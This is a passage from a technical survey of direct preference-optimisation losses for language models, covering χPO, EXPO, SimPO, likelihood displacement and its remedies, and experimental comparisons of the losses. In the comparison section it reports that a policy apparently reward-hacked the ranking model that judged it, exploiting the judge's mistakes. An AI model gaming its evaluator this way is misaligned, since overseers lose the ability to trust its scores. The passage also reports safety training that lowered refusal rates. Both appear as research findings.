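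If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R/β). Under χPO's penalty, the limit is roughly 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11. Both penalties limit decreases equally, because φ(z) is close to log z when z is small. χPO therefore limits how much a policy can favour rare responses, but does little more than DPO to stop it from suppressing rejected ones.

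The change also breaks the tie between policies A and B in the three-response example. The difference in φ between the chosen and rejected responses is 2.1 for policy A and 1.2 for policy B, so χPO gives policy A the lower loss. But the problem remains, because a policy with probabilities of 6%, 0.8% and 93% would match policy A's loss by making the rejected response even less likely.

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO's reward falls short of any comparison policy's by an amount at most proportional to √(C/n), where C is the comparison policy's average ratio and n is the number of pairs. The amount of data χPO needs therefore depends only on how well the data cover that policy, while the amount DPO needs depends on the worst-covered policy the network could represent. The paper also gives an example in which DPO can't match χPO at any value of β, because it either over-optimises or stays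 too close to the reference model.

The guarantee holds only if the reference model generated the pairs, preferences follow Bradley-Terry, and the network can represent the optimal policy. The bound contains a factor of exp(2R), which is about 22,000 for R = 5. The best β depends on quantities the developer does not know, and a default choice gives a weaker bound. χPO clips the scaled difference in φ to between −2R and 2R. The gradient is zero for pairs above the upper limit, as with a hinge loss, and also for pairs that the policy misorders badly enough to fall below the lower limit.

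Adding a supervised term to DPO is a simpler remedy, and several papers from 2024 offer similar guarantees for it. Huang and colleagues object that those proofs assume a convexity property that language models lack, and show that the guarantee fails without it. A supervised term may still help in practice, but those proofs don't explain why.

### Limits shared by the whole family

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, argue that some of these problems remain whatever the choice of f. Their results cover every loss of the form f(βρ) where f has at most one minimum, and losses that replace the logarithm with another increasing function of the probability ratio. Without its clipping, χPO also fits this description.

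Training can move the policy away from the reference model even on prompts where the reference model is already ideal. Suppose 73% of people prefer the first of two responses, and the reference model already writes the two in a ratio of 73 to 27. If the policy is meant to reflect people's preferences, it should not change. But it starts at ρ = 0, where the loss slopes downwards, so training moves it. At the DPO optimum with β = 1, the first response's share of the pair rises to 88%, and with β = 0.1 it rises to 99.998%. Hu and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any loss in the family that improves the policy on prompts where the reference model is poor must make it worse on prompts where the reference model is ideal. This happens because the loss applies the same regularisation to both kinds of prompt.

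As β grows, the optimal policy approaches the reference model, and as β shrinks towards zero, it approaches a policy that always writes the single most preferred response. Neither policy writes each response as often as people's preferences would suggest, and no loss in the family approaches a policy that does. With one label per pair, DPO does not interpolate between the two extremes, because its ideal margins are infinite and its minimisers do not depend on the reference model at any β. Hu and colleagues attribute the reference model's influence in practice to early stopping and other constraints on training.

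How serious these limits are depends on the aim. RLHF with a KL penalty has the same optimum as DPO, so the 73% example also applies to RLHF. The move from 73% to 88% is an improvement for someone who wants the best answer every time. It is a fault only if the policy should keep the variety in people's preferences, which is how Hu and colleagues define optimal.

They propose two alternative losses under the name EXPO. The first adds a penalty, weighted by λ, to a logistic loss on the policy's own probabilities:

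log(1 + π_θ(y_l|x)/π_θ(y_w|x)) + λ · KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

The KL divergence here is in the opposite direction to the one in RLHF. It averages over the reference model's samples, so training doesn't require sampling from the policy. It becomes large when the policy assigns very low probability to responses that the reference model often generates. In the three-response example it is 0.12 for policy A and 1.65 for policy B, so this loss clearly distinguishes them.

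The second loss is a squared error. If p_θ is the policy's probability of writing the chosen response, given that it writes one of the two, and p_ref is the same quantity for the reference model, the loss is

(p_θ − [λ · p_ref + (1 − λ)])²

When 73% of labels favour one response and the reference model also gives it a 73% share, the best p_θ for that response is 73% for every λ, so the policy does not move. But p_θ is 75% for both policy A and policy B, so the second EXPO loss, like DPO, does not account for the probability they give to unseen responses.

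In a test with three responses whose ideal probabilities were 60%, 30% and 10%, EXPO recovered those probabilities at a very small λ, while DPO and IPO put all the probability on the first response. Hu and colleagues also trained Pythia 2.8B on film reviews and on Anthropic's dialogue data. With GPT-4 as judge, they report significantly higher win rates for both EXPO losses than for DPO and IPO. The small model and automated judge make the Pythia experiments a modest test, but the three-response results match the theory closely.

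### Training without a reference model

SimPO removes the reference model from the loss. Çağatan and Akgün derive a loss of this kind by changing the RLHF objective to reward entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability, instead of penalising KL divergence. The best policy is then proportional to exp(r(x, y)/α), where α is the weight of the entropy term. Solving for the reward and subtracting one response's reward from the other's, as in DPO's derivation, gives a logistic loss on the policy's own log-probabilities. SimPO adds length normalisation and an offset, neither of which follows from the derivation.

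Rewarding entropy is equivalent to penalising KL divergence from a model that makes every response equally likely. Almost all possible strings of tokens are nonsense, so that model is a much worse reference than the SFT model.

Çağatan and Akgün tested the entropy objective in their online experiments. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where KL-penalised training works well, all three Pythia models quickly over-optimised, whatever the weight of the entropy term. At 10⁻⁷, the smallest and largest models trained stably, but the smallest did about as well without the entropy term. The middle model, with 2.8 billion parameters, over-optimised even at 5 × 10⁻⁸ and never beat its SFT starting point. Entropy tended to rise in the runs that failed and fall in those that succeeded, so rewarding entropy may have contributed to the failures.

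These failures don't carry over directly to SimPO, which performs well on fixed datasets. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the dataset and the offset partly replace the reference model. SimPO learns only from existing responses, whereas an online policy keeps generating new text and can find the reward model's mistakes. They did not test this explanation separately. SimPO's developers also use low learning rates, which would limit how far the policy moves in a single run.

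Dropping the reference model may have a cost outside chat. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) report accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems for two of the models on which SimPO beat DPO in the earlier AlpacaEval 2 comparison:

| | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Base |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.8% | 55.5% |
| SimPO | 36.6% | 53.0% |
| α-DPO | 29.3% | 45.4% |

SimPO was less accurate than DPO on both models. SimPO differs from DPO in its length normalisation and offset as well as its lack of a reference model, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the reference model. The missing reference model could explain the lower accuracy, since nothing in SimPO's loss ties the policy to what the SFT model could already do. However, α-DPO keeps the SFT model as part of its reference and lost far more accuracy relative to DPO. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions,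 SimPO and DPO were within half a point of each other on both models.

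## Why the chosen response can lose probability

Suppose training has given the chosen response a log-ratio of −7 and the rejected response a log-ratio of −17. The margin ρ is 10, the same as if the log-ratios were +5 and −5, so any loss that depends only on ρ has the same value in both cases. With β = 0.1, the logistic loss is 0.31 and the hinge loss is zero. However, a log-ratio of +5 means the chosen response is 148 times as likely as under the reference model, while −7 means its probability has fallen to e^(−7), or 0.09%, of its reference value.

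The average log-probability of the chosen responses can fall during training even as the loss decreases. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement.

### How the two gradients interact

Each update pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down, but both depend on the same weights. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Their inner product ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ is large and positive when the same change to the weights would make both responses more likely. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, show that one small step of gradient descent changes the log-probabilities by approximately

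- chosen: C · (‖g_w‖² − ⟨g_w, g_l⟩)
- rejected: C · (⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − ‖g_l‖²)

where C is the learning rate times the pair's gradient weight. The chosen response therefore loses probability when

⟨g_w, g_l⟩ > ‖g_w‖²

The margin still rises, by C‖g_w − g_l‖². With C = 1, three examples are:

| ‖g_w‖² | ‖g_l‖² | ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 | +2 | −7 | +9 |
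| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

When the inner product is 5, both responses become more likely if the chosen response has the larger gradient, and less likely if the rejected response does. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected response often has the larger gradient, so both usually become less likely. When both become more likely, that is also a problem if the rejected response is unsafe.

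Replacing the logistic loss with a hinge changes only C. For a single pair, this affects the size of the step but not whether the chosen response's probability rises or falls. The loss matters more on a full dataset, where it determines how much each pair contributes to the update.

### Words that both responses share

Suppose the chosen response is "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the rejected one is "It has a negative sentiment based on my judgement". Training pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down, and these effects cancel on the shared opening, "It has a". At the next word, training makes "positive" more likely and "negative" less likely.

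The remaining words are the same in both responses, but their contexts differ slightly. The push on a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. If "sentiment" has a probability of 90% after "positive" and 80% after "negative", the upward push is 0.1 and the downward push is 0.2. The model treats the two contexts similarly, so the stronger downward push also lowers the word's probability in the chosen response. Yuan and colleagues prove this for a simplified model, assuming that the shared words are at least as likely in the chosen response as in the rejected one. Each additional shared word after the difference lowers the chosen response's probability further.

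They tested the prediction by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen response gained probability when each response was a single word. It lost probability when both responses had the same short ending, and lost more when the ending was longer.

### Where the lost probability goes

Razin and colleagues show that displacement can happen even when the chosen and rejected responses share no words. They trained three models with DPO, using one prompt per run. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and each response was a single token. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen response's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

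| Model | Preference | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Variants of "No" and "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | Variants of "No", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | Variants of "Yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Variants of "Sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Moving probability from "Yes" to "yes" is harmless, but moving it from "No" to "Yes" reverses the answer.

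The reversal comes from how the model scores tokens. It represents the text so far as a vector, the hidden embedding, and scores each token by the inner product of the hidden embedding and the token's own vector. Training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the token vectors are single numbers: +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Training on a preference for "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding by −1 − (−2) = +1. This raises the score of "Yes" by 1 and lowers "No" by 1 and "Never" by 2. "No" rises relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" rises relative to both. Training also adjusts the token vectors, which helps "No", so whether "No" loses probability depends on which effect is stronger.

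Razin and colleagues prove that, in this single-token setting, the chosen token could not lose probability if the hidden embedding stayed fixed. They use this result to argue against Ren and Sutherland's earlier explanation, the squeezing effect, in which lowering the rejected token's probability shifts that probability to tokens that are already likely. The squeezing effect also occurs when the hidden embedding is fixed, so it cannot fully explain displacement.

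The chosen response's probability may start to fall only after an initial rise. Yan and colleagues trained a small network on four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the preference pairs. The chosen responses first gained probability and then lost it to the two unseen responses. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports the same rise and fall for the chosen response, while the rejected response's probability fell throughout.

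Yan and colleagues attribute the later fall to the loss's gradient with respect to the rejected response's probability, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. This explanation is incomplete, because training updates the weights rather than the probabilities directly, and the loss's gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities are equal in size. The factor 1 − p is a more likely reason. It makes g_l larger as the rejected tokens become less likely and g_w smaller as the chosen tokens become more likely.

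Some of the lost probability may go to paraphrases of the chosen response. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one gradient step on a pair also raised the probability of responses similar in meaning to the chosen one, but hardly affected an unrelated response. The paper suggests this "semantic spillover" as a possible cause of displacement, which would be benign in that case.

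### A score that predicts displacement

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden embeddings across the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses, the score is

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

The score has the same form as the gradient condition but uses hidden embeddings instead of gradients. A higher score means the responses are more similar and predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The score takes little compute because it needs only one pass through the data and no gradients.

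To test it, they ranked the pairs in two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, by score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs with low, medium or high scores. On UltraFeedback, the chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores. In the lowest-scoring groups, the chosen responses gained probability.

Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict displacement. This limits how far the explanation based on shared words applies to ordinary preference data, where responses usually differ in many places. Length affects CHES, and high-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response, so Razin and colleagues also define a length-normalised version.

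### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then trained two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench. Each model wrote two responses per prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred response. Otherwise, a reward model chose between them.

DPO reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, so most pairs resembled the preference for "No" over "Never". As the chosen refusals lost probability, some of that probability went to answers that complied with the request.

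Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% worked similarly, but the refusal rate fell again with more pairs. Adding a supervised term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did.

The low-scoring pairs were more likely to contain one refusal and one compliant answer, so filtering may have helped partly because the remaining labels reflected the distinction the developers cared about. A simpler filter that removed pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers might have some of the same benefit.

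### Likelihood over-optimisation

A higher probability for the chosen response does not always produce a better model. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss. The main term of the hinge loss did not use a reference model, but a second term was included to keep the chosen response more likely than under the reference model. They used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other chat models.

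The best results usually came when the chosen responses had intermediate log-probabilities. The largest gap between chosen and rejected responses did not give the best answers either. A curve that rises and then falls fitted the results about 25% more closely than a straight line, although a more flexible curve always fits at least as well as a straight line.

Higher log-probabilities were associated with better recall of facts on two question-answering benchmarks, and lower ones with more varied output. Shi and colleagues suggest that this variety helps the model handle new prompts, up to a point. The evidence is mostly correlational, since changing β or the length of training affects many properties of the policy at once.

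They also identify two warning signs that a policy has moved too far. In the DPO and IPO runs, the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens rose and then fell, often turning at about the same time as answer quality. In the hinge runs, the entropy kept rising, but the ten tokens' combined probability fell, so the model was more likely to pick an unsuitable word. A developer could monitor both quantities during training and stop early.

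### Longer training and a gap in the KL penalty

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) traces displacement to the KL penalty behind DPO. The penalty is the sum of π_ref · z log z over all responses, where z is the probability ratio from the χPO formula. Each term is lowest at z = 1/e, or about 37% of the reference probability, rather than at z = 1. The responses cannot all fall to 37% together because their probabilities must add up to 1.

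The same DPO loss also follows from an objective that penalises only the responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as those in the pair, the best policy for this objective gives each response in the pair at most 37% of its reference probability. The DPO loss therefore allows such a policy, though training may not find it.

Their experiments show how persistent the fall can be. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four passes through the data. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing it in every later pass. GPT-4 compared the trained models' summaries with those of the starting model:

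| Passes through the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO, a proposed alternative, replaces log z in the implicit reward with (log z)/z, where z is the policy-to-reference probability ratio. The new term comes from a penalty that is lowest at z = 1. With β = 0.01, as in these runs, a rejected response with a log-ratio of −6 adds 24 to the scaled margin under SquaredPO but only 0.06 under DPO. If the chosen response's probability has not changed, SquaredPO's loss is then close to zero, which limits further movement.

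Under SquaredPO, 4.21% of chosen responses kept losing probability after the first pass. Its win rate never rose much above 50%, so these runs are stronger evidence that it avoided damage than that it improved the summaries. Pipano and colleagues used standard settings for DPO and did not tune SquaredPO. They prove that a penalty must have its minimum at or above z = 1 to resist displacement, but not that this is sufficient.

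### Whether the fall is a fault

The chosen response's probability can correctly fall if better responses exist. Suppose the chosen response has a reward of 1, the rejected response 0 and all other responses 2. The reference model gives the first two 10% each. With β = 1, the optimal RLHF policy gives the chosen response 4.3% and the rejected one 1.6%. Both lose probability to the better responses, and ρ equals the reward gap of 1. A pairwise loss cannot identify these better responses, because the pair contains no information about them.

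Some fall in probability is also expected when the reference model wrote both responses. On new pairs of this kind, the average log-ratio across chosen and rejected responses is −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which is negative whenever the two models differ. If the average margin is 10, the chosen responses have an average log-ratio of 5 minus this divergence, so they cannot average +5 while the rejected responses average −5. This limit does not apply to training pairs that the policy has memorised or to pairs written by other models.

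When the chosen response loses probability, the effect depends on which responses gain it. An open-ended question has many good answers, so the probability of one exact wording is a poor measure of quality. Razin and colleagues accept that displacement may often be benign in general chat training, where DPO has worked well. In mathematics, most alternatives to a correct solution are wrong, so almost any displacement is harmful.

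### Remedies and their costs

Most remedies increase the weight on the chosen response's gradient or reduce the weight on the rejected one's. The table compares different weights for the earlier pair, which has ‖g_w‖² = 4, ‖g_l‖² = 9 and ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ = 5.

| Change to the loss | Weight on chosen | Weight on rejected | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
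| Weak supervised term | 1.5 | 1 | +1 | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| Strong supervised term | 3 | 1 | +7 | +6 | +1 |
| Rejected response down-weighted | 1 | 2/3 | +0.7 | −1 | +1.7 |
| Rejected response down-weighted further | 1 | 1/2 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1 |

SLiC-HF adds a supervised term, −λ log π_θ(y_w|x), to its loss, and Shi and colleagues note that Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron also used one. A strong term can undermine the comparison, because when ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ exceeds ‖g_w‖², which is exactly when displacement occurs, supervised training on the chosen response alone raises the rejected response's log-probability more than the chosen one's. The term also teaches the policy to imitate the chosen response, which doesn't help if the policy can already write a better one. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the term made little difference to quality when it did not change the chosen responses' log-probability,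 and raising that log-probability too far could make the answers worse.

DPOP applies its penalty only when the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model. In the form that Yuan and colleagues give, its loss is

−log σ(βρ − λ · max(0, log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_w|x)))

With β = 0.1 and λ = 1, chosen and rejected log-ratios of −7 and −17 give a DPOP loss of 6.0, while +5 and −5 still give 0.31. DPO gives both pairs the same loss. However, DPOP's penalty is inside the logistic function, so a large enough fall in the rejected response's log-ratio can outweigh it. With log-ratios of −7 and −107, the loss is only 0.05. On Reddit summaries, Yuan and colleagues found that DPOP and the methods with a supervised term raised the chosen responses' log-probability, whereas DPO lowered it.

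Xu and colleagues describe a version of DPO that multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a number γ between 0 and 1. The best value differs between pairs. In the table, γ = 2/3 moves the probabilities of both responses in the intended directions, but γ = 1/2 makes the rejected response more likely. Yuan and colleagues propose setting the ratio of the two weights from the gradient sizes, which here gives γ = ‖g_w‖/‖g_l‖ = 2/3. To first order, this guarantees that neither probability moves the wrong way, but the loss then requires information about each response's gradient. *ACPO* (2026) also treats the two responses asymmetrically, in models that process both images and text.

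Filtering leaves the loss unchanged but discards data, up to 95% of it in the refusal experiment. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, still describe displacement as a critical issue and argue that the discarded pairs may contain useful comparisons. Their method, ComPO, sets aside pairs whose two responses have similar log-probabilities under the reference model. It makes small random changes to the policy's output layer, checks whether each change makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable, and combines these yes-or-no results into an update. Chen, Chen and colleagues report gains over existing methods on five model families, although each update requires testing many random changes.

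### What the hinge loss changes

A hinge loss limits how long a pair contributes to displacement. Suppose the chosen response's log-ratio keeps falling by 1 for every 3 that the margin gains, as in the example. With β = 0.1, the hinge stops at a margin of 10, where the chosen response has a log-ratio of −3.3 and 3.6% of its original probability. If a logistic loss took the margin to 50, the log-ratio would be −16.7 and the chosen response would have less than a ten-millionth of its original probability. Raising β to 0.5 lowers the hinge target to 2 and leaves the chosen response with 51%.

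The hinge loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected log-ratios. With a target of 10, a chosen log-ratio of −7 and a rejected one of −17 satisfy the loss as fully as +5 and −5 do. Once the pair reaches its target, nothing in the loss restores the chosen response's probability, and updates for other pairs can lower it further. Razin and colleagues also found displacement with IPO, despite its finite target, and their analysis covers the hinge for pairs below the target.

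A developer using either loss can detect the problem from the chosen response's implicit reward in TRL's logs. With β = 0.1, the reward is −0.7 for a log-ratio of −7 and +0.5 for a log-ratio of +5.

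## What experiments comparing the losses found

To compare two losses fairly, researchers need to start from the same model, train on the same pairs and tune β separately for each loss. Published comparisons differ in how closely they do this, which is partly why they disagree about which loss is best.

### The 2023 grid of losses and data

Liu and colleagues ran the first direct test of the hinge against the logistic loss as part of their work on RSO. They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model in nine ways, combining three losses with three sources of pairs. The losses were DPO's logistic loss, the normalised hinge, and SLiC's plain hinge, which has no reference model. The pairs were:

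- human pairs, the original human comparisons of responses from other models
- SFT pairs, which the SFT model wrote and the 11-billion-parameter ranking model labelled
- RSO pairs, which the same ranking model labelled after rejection sampling had favoured responses with high rewards.

The table shows how often a general language model, PaLM 2-L, preferred the policy's response over the target text from the SFT data. For dialogue, the target was the response people chose in the original comparison.

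| Task and loss | Human pairs | SFT pairs | RSO pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, logistic | 67.72% | 69.02% | 71.86% |
| Summaries, normalised hinge | 66.63% | 68.46% | 70.84% |
| Summaries, plain hinge | 60.54% | 67.34% | 69.26% |
| Dialogue, logistic | 24.01% | 39.56% | 40.98% |
| Dialogue, normalised hinge | 22.89% | 35.96% | 38.58% |
| Dialogue, plain hinge | 15.69% | 30.66% | 32.56% |

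On dialogue, replacing the human pairs with RSO pairs added 16 to 17 points under every loss, while replacing the normalised hinge with the logistic loss added only 1 to 4 points. Most of the gain from the RSO pairs came from using the SFT model's own responses, and rejection sampling added another 1.4 to 2.6 points.

Learning from rejected responses also mattered more than the shape of the loss. The RAFT baseline, which fine-tuned the model on only the best sampled response to each prompt, reached 54% on summaries and 25% on dialogue, both about 15 points below the logistic loss on SFT pairs.

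The plain hinge scored 1 to 7 points lower than the normalised one, which suggests that the reference model helps. But Liu and colleagues used the same multiplier, 0.05, for all three losses. With that multiplier, the plain hinge requires the policy's own log-probability gap to reach 20, whereas SLiC-HF had used a target of 1. A better-tuned plain hinge might have reduced the difference in scores.

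The logistic loss beat the normalised hinge in all six comparisons, but its lead on summaries was about one point or less. A lead that small is weak evidence, because the paper reports win rates of both 69.02% and 68.51% for what appears to be the same policy, trained with the logistic loss on SFT pairs.

### Disagreement between the automated judges

When the ranking model that had labelled the pairs also judged the summaries, the order of the losses reversed. With RSO pairs, the plain hinge scored 93.4%, the normalised hinge 92.8% and the logistic loss 92.4%. Liu and colleagues attribute the plain hinge's high score to reward hacking, the exploitation of a judge's mistakes.

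A separate reward model, based on PaLM 2-S and trained as a more reliable check, gave the same order as the ranking model, with 84.4% for the plain hinge, 83.5% for the normalised hinge and 82.2% for the logistic loss. This agreement doesn't rule out reward hacking, because both models were trained on the same human comparisons and may share mistakes. The conflict with PaLM 2-L could also arise because it scores a different kind of summary more highly. On dialogue there was no such conflict, and the plain hinge came last by every measure.

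Scores from the PaLM 2-S reward model also showed no overall advantage for the logistic loss over the normalised hinge. With two tasks and three sources of pairs, there were six comparisons, and each loss scored higher in three.

Two other choices make small differences hard to interpret. For each run, Liu and colleagues kept the checkpoint that the ranking model scored highest, which favours any policy that exploits that model. They also reported win rates without adjusting for response length.

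Increasing the policy's size changed the results more than changing the loss did. An 11-billion-parameter policy trained with the logistic loss had a win rate between 85% and 86% on summaries, as judged by PaLM 2-L, for all three sources of preference pairs. On dialogue the source still mattered, with win rates of 53% for human pairs and 70% for RSO pairs. Liu and colleagues did not train the hinge losses at this size.

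### The human ratings

Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk then compared policies trained with the same loss on each of the three sources of pairs. For each prompt, they saw one anonymous response from each policy, in random order. They picked the best response and scored each one from 1 to 5. Three raters did each task, and the majority decided which response won. The table gives the share of prompts each policy won, with its average score in brackets.

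| Task and loss | Human pairs | SFT pairs | RSO pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, logistic | 21% (3.84) | 10% (3.74) | 48% (4.02) |
| Summaries, normalised hinge | 21% (3.80) | 11% (3.68) | 46% (3.97) |
| Dialogue, logistic | 15% (3.04) | 22% (3.21) | 31% (3.37) |
| Dialogue, normalised hinge | 13% (3.33) | 22% (3.56) | 33% (3.60) |

Raters clearly preferred responses from models trained on RSO pairs, under both losses. The ratings are weaker evidence about the losses, because no rater saw responses from both side by side. Average scores were about 0.05 higher for the logistic loss on summaries and 0.2 to 0.35 higher for the hinge loss on dialogue, where PaLM 2-L had favoured the logistic loss. One loss's responses may have gone to stricter raters than the other's. Liu and colleagues conclude that the two losses perform similarly.

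The human ratings are also a reason to distrust small differences between automated scores. On summaries, people chose the policy trained on human pairs about twice as often as the one trained on SFT pairs, but PaLM 2-L and both reward models had ranked the policy trained on SFT pairs higher.

### Comparing losses after tuning each one

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough tuning. It compares eight methods, testing at least six values of β for each and, in most cases, three or four learning rates. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days.

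Four of the methods were pairwise: DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO. ORPO applies a logistic loss to the difference between two log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the response's probability averaged over tokens. The original ORPO had no β and included a supervised term, but Gorbatovski and colleagues added a β and moved the supervised training into a separate stage.

The other four methods were pointwise, which means that the loss has separate terms for the two responses. If a and b are the scores of the chosen and rejected response, a typical pointwise loss is

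−log σ(βa) − log σ(−βb)

Adding 10 to both scores changes this loss but leaves a pairwise loss such as −log σ(β(a − b)) unchanged.

Except in the last column, the table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 results for Llama 3.1 8B trained on UltraFeedback. The last column gives the average accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B on six sets of mathematics problems after training on mathematics preference pairs.

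| Method | Best β on Llama | Best win rate | Average of three best settings | Qwen mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.003 | 26.8% | 26.2% | 32.8% |
| IPO | 0.001 | 28.2% | 27.1% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | 1.0 | 27.7% | 27.0% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | 0.5 | 28.3% | 25.7% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero (pointwise) | 0.003 | 23.2% | 22.5% | 30.8% |
| NCA (pointwise) | 0.0003 | 23.2% | 22.5% | 30.8% |
| Cal-DPO (pointwise) | 0.0003 | 23.2% | 22.8% | 31.0% |
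| ASFT (pointwise) | 0.1 | 20.8% | 20.3% | 30.8% |

The four pairwise methods finished within 1.5 points of each other on Llama, and each score has a standard error of about 0.8. ORPO had the best single run but the lowest average over its three best settings, so the ranking of the four is uncertain. Choosing the best of about twenty runs by their test scores also slightly inflates every method's result.

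The title is therefore accurate for the pairwise methods but not for all eight. On Llama 3.1 8B, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one, by about 5 points on average. The same was true on Mistral 7B and, by a smaller margin, on the mathematics problems, which need no language model as judge. The gap mostly disappeared on Llama 3.2 3B, where all eight methods had win rates between 10% and 12%. On Reddit summaries, seven of the eight methods won more than 90% of comparisons against the dataset's summaries.

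Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity. Some prompts get higher scores than others for both responses, and a pointwise loss penalises that difference even when the model already ranks the pair correctly. A large model on an easy task has capacity to spare, while a small model on a hard task does badly with either kind of loss. The gap between pointwise and pairwise losses should therefore be widest between these extremes. Networks with one to eight hidden units, trained 1,000 times per setting on artificial data, showed this pattern.

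Under this explanation, a pairwise loss has an advantage because it ignores changes that affect both responses equally. But the same property also lets the chosen response lose probability while the margin grows. On these benchmarks, the benefit seems to have outweighed the harm.

### Why β may matter more than the choice of loss

The best β for DPO varied about 30-fold, from 0.003 for Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback to 0.05 on summaries and 0.1 for Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics. A comparison that fixed β at the common default of 0.1 could therefore have put DPO at a large disadvantage on UltraFeedback. Tuning the new β in ORPO raised its win rate by 3.5 points, more than twice the spread between the pairwise methods.

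The small values of β may also explain why those methods tied. With β = 0.003, DPO's gradient weight falls by only about 7% as the margin rises from 0 to 50. Gorbatovski and colleagues use the original form of IPO, in which β = 0.001 sets a target of 500, so IPO's weight falls by 10% over the same range. Both losses are therefore nearly linear in this range, and pairs within it get almost equal weight. If most margins stayed there during the single pass through the data, the two losses would have behaved similarly.

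Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test a hinge loss, but a normalised hinge with β = 0.003 would probably have tied as well, because its target is 333 and it is exactly linear below that. The 2025 RePO experiments compared DPO with a hinge that uses a reference model, and the hinge scored 2 to 3 points higher on two models.

The reference model helped when the starting policy was weak. Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated the Llama 3.1 8B experiment after supervised fine-tuning on only part of the UltraChat dataset. With 1% to 5% of the data, DPO and IPO did better than the pairwise methods that don't use a reference model. With about 10%, all the methods came within 5% of their full-data scores.

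### The IFEval ranking

Xu and colleagues compared losses on three newer models using IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Checking by program avoids the biases of a language-model judge. They trained low-rank adapters on UltraFeedback and repeated each run with five random seeds, so the results also show how much scores vary by chance.

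| Method | DeepSeek-R1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPO-S | 66.8 ± 0.3% | 61.4 ± 0.4% | 76.5 ± 0.3% |
| TPO-H | 66.4 ± 0.3% | 60.8 ± 0.3% | 76.1 ± 0.9% |
| SimPO | 66.5 ± 0.6% | 60.9 ± 0.2% | 73.9 ± 1.4% |
| DPO | 65.1 ± 0.2% | 60.6 ± 0.8% | 71.9 ± 0.6% |
| KTO | 64.2 ± 0.8% | 60.4 ± 0.5% | 72.2 ± 1.0% |
| Conservative DPO | 64.1 ± 0.7% | 59.8 ± 0.4% | 70.6 ± 0.5% |
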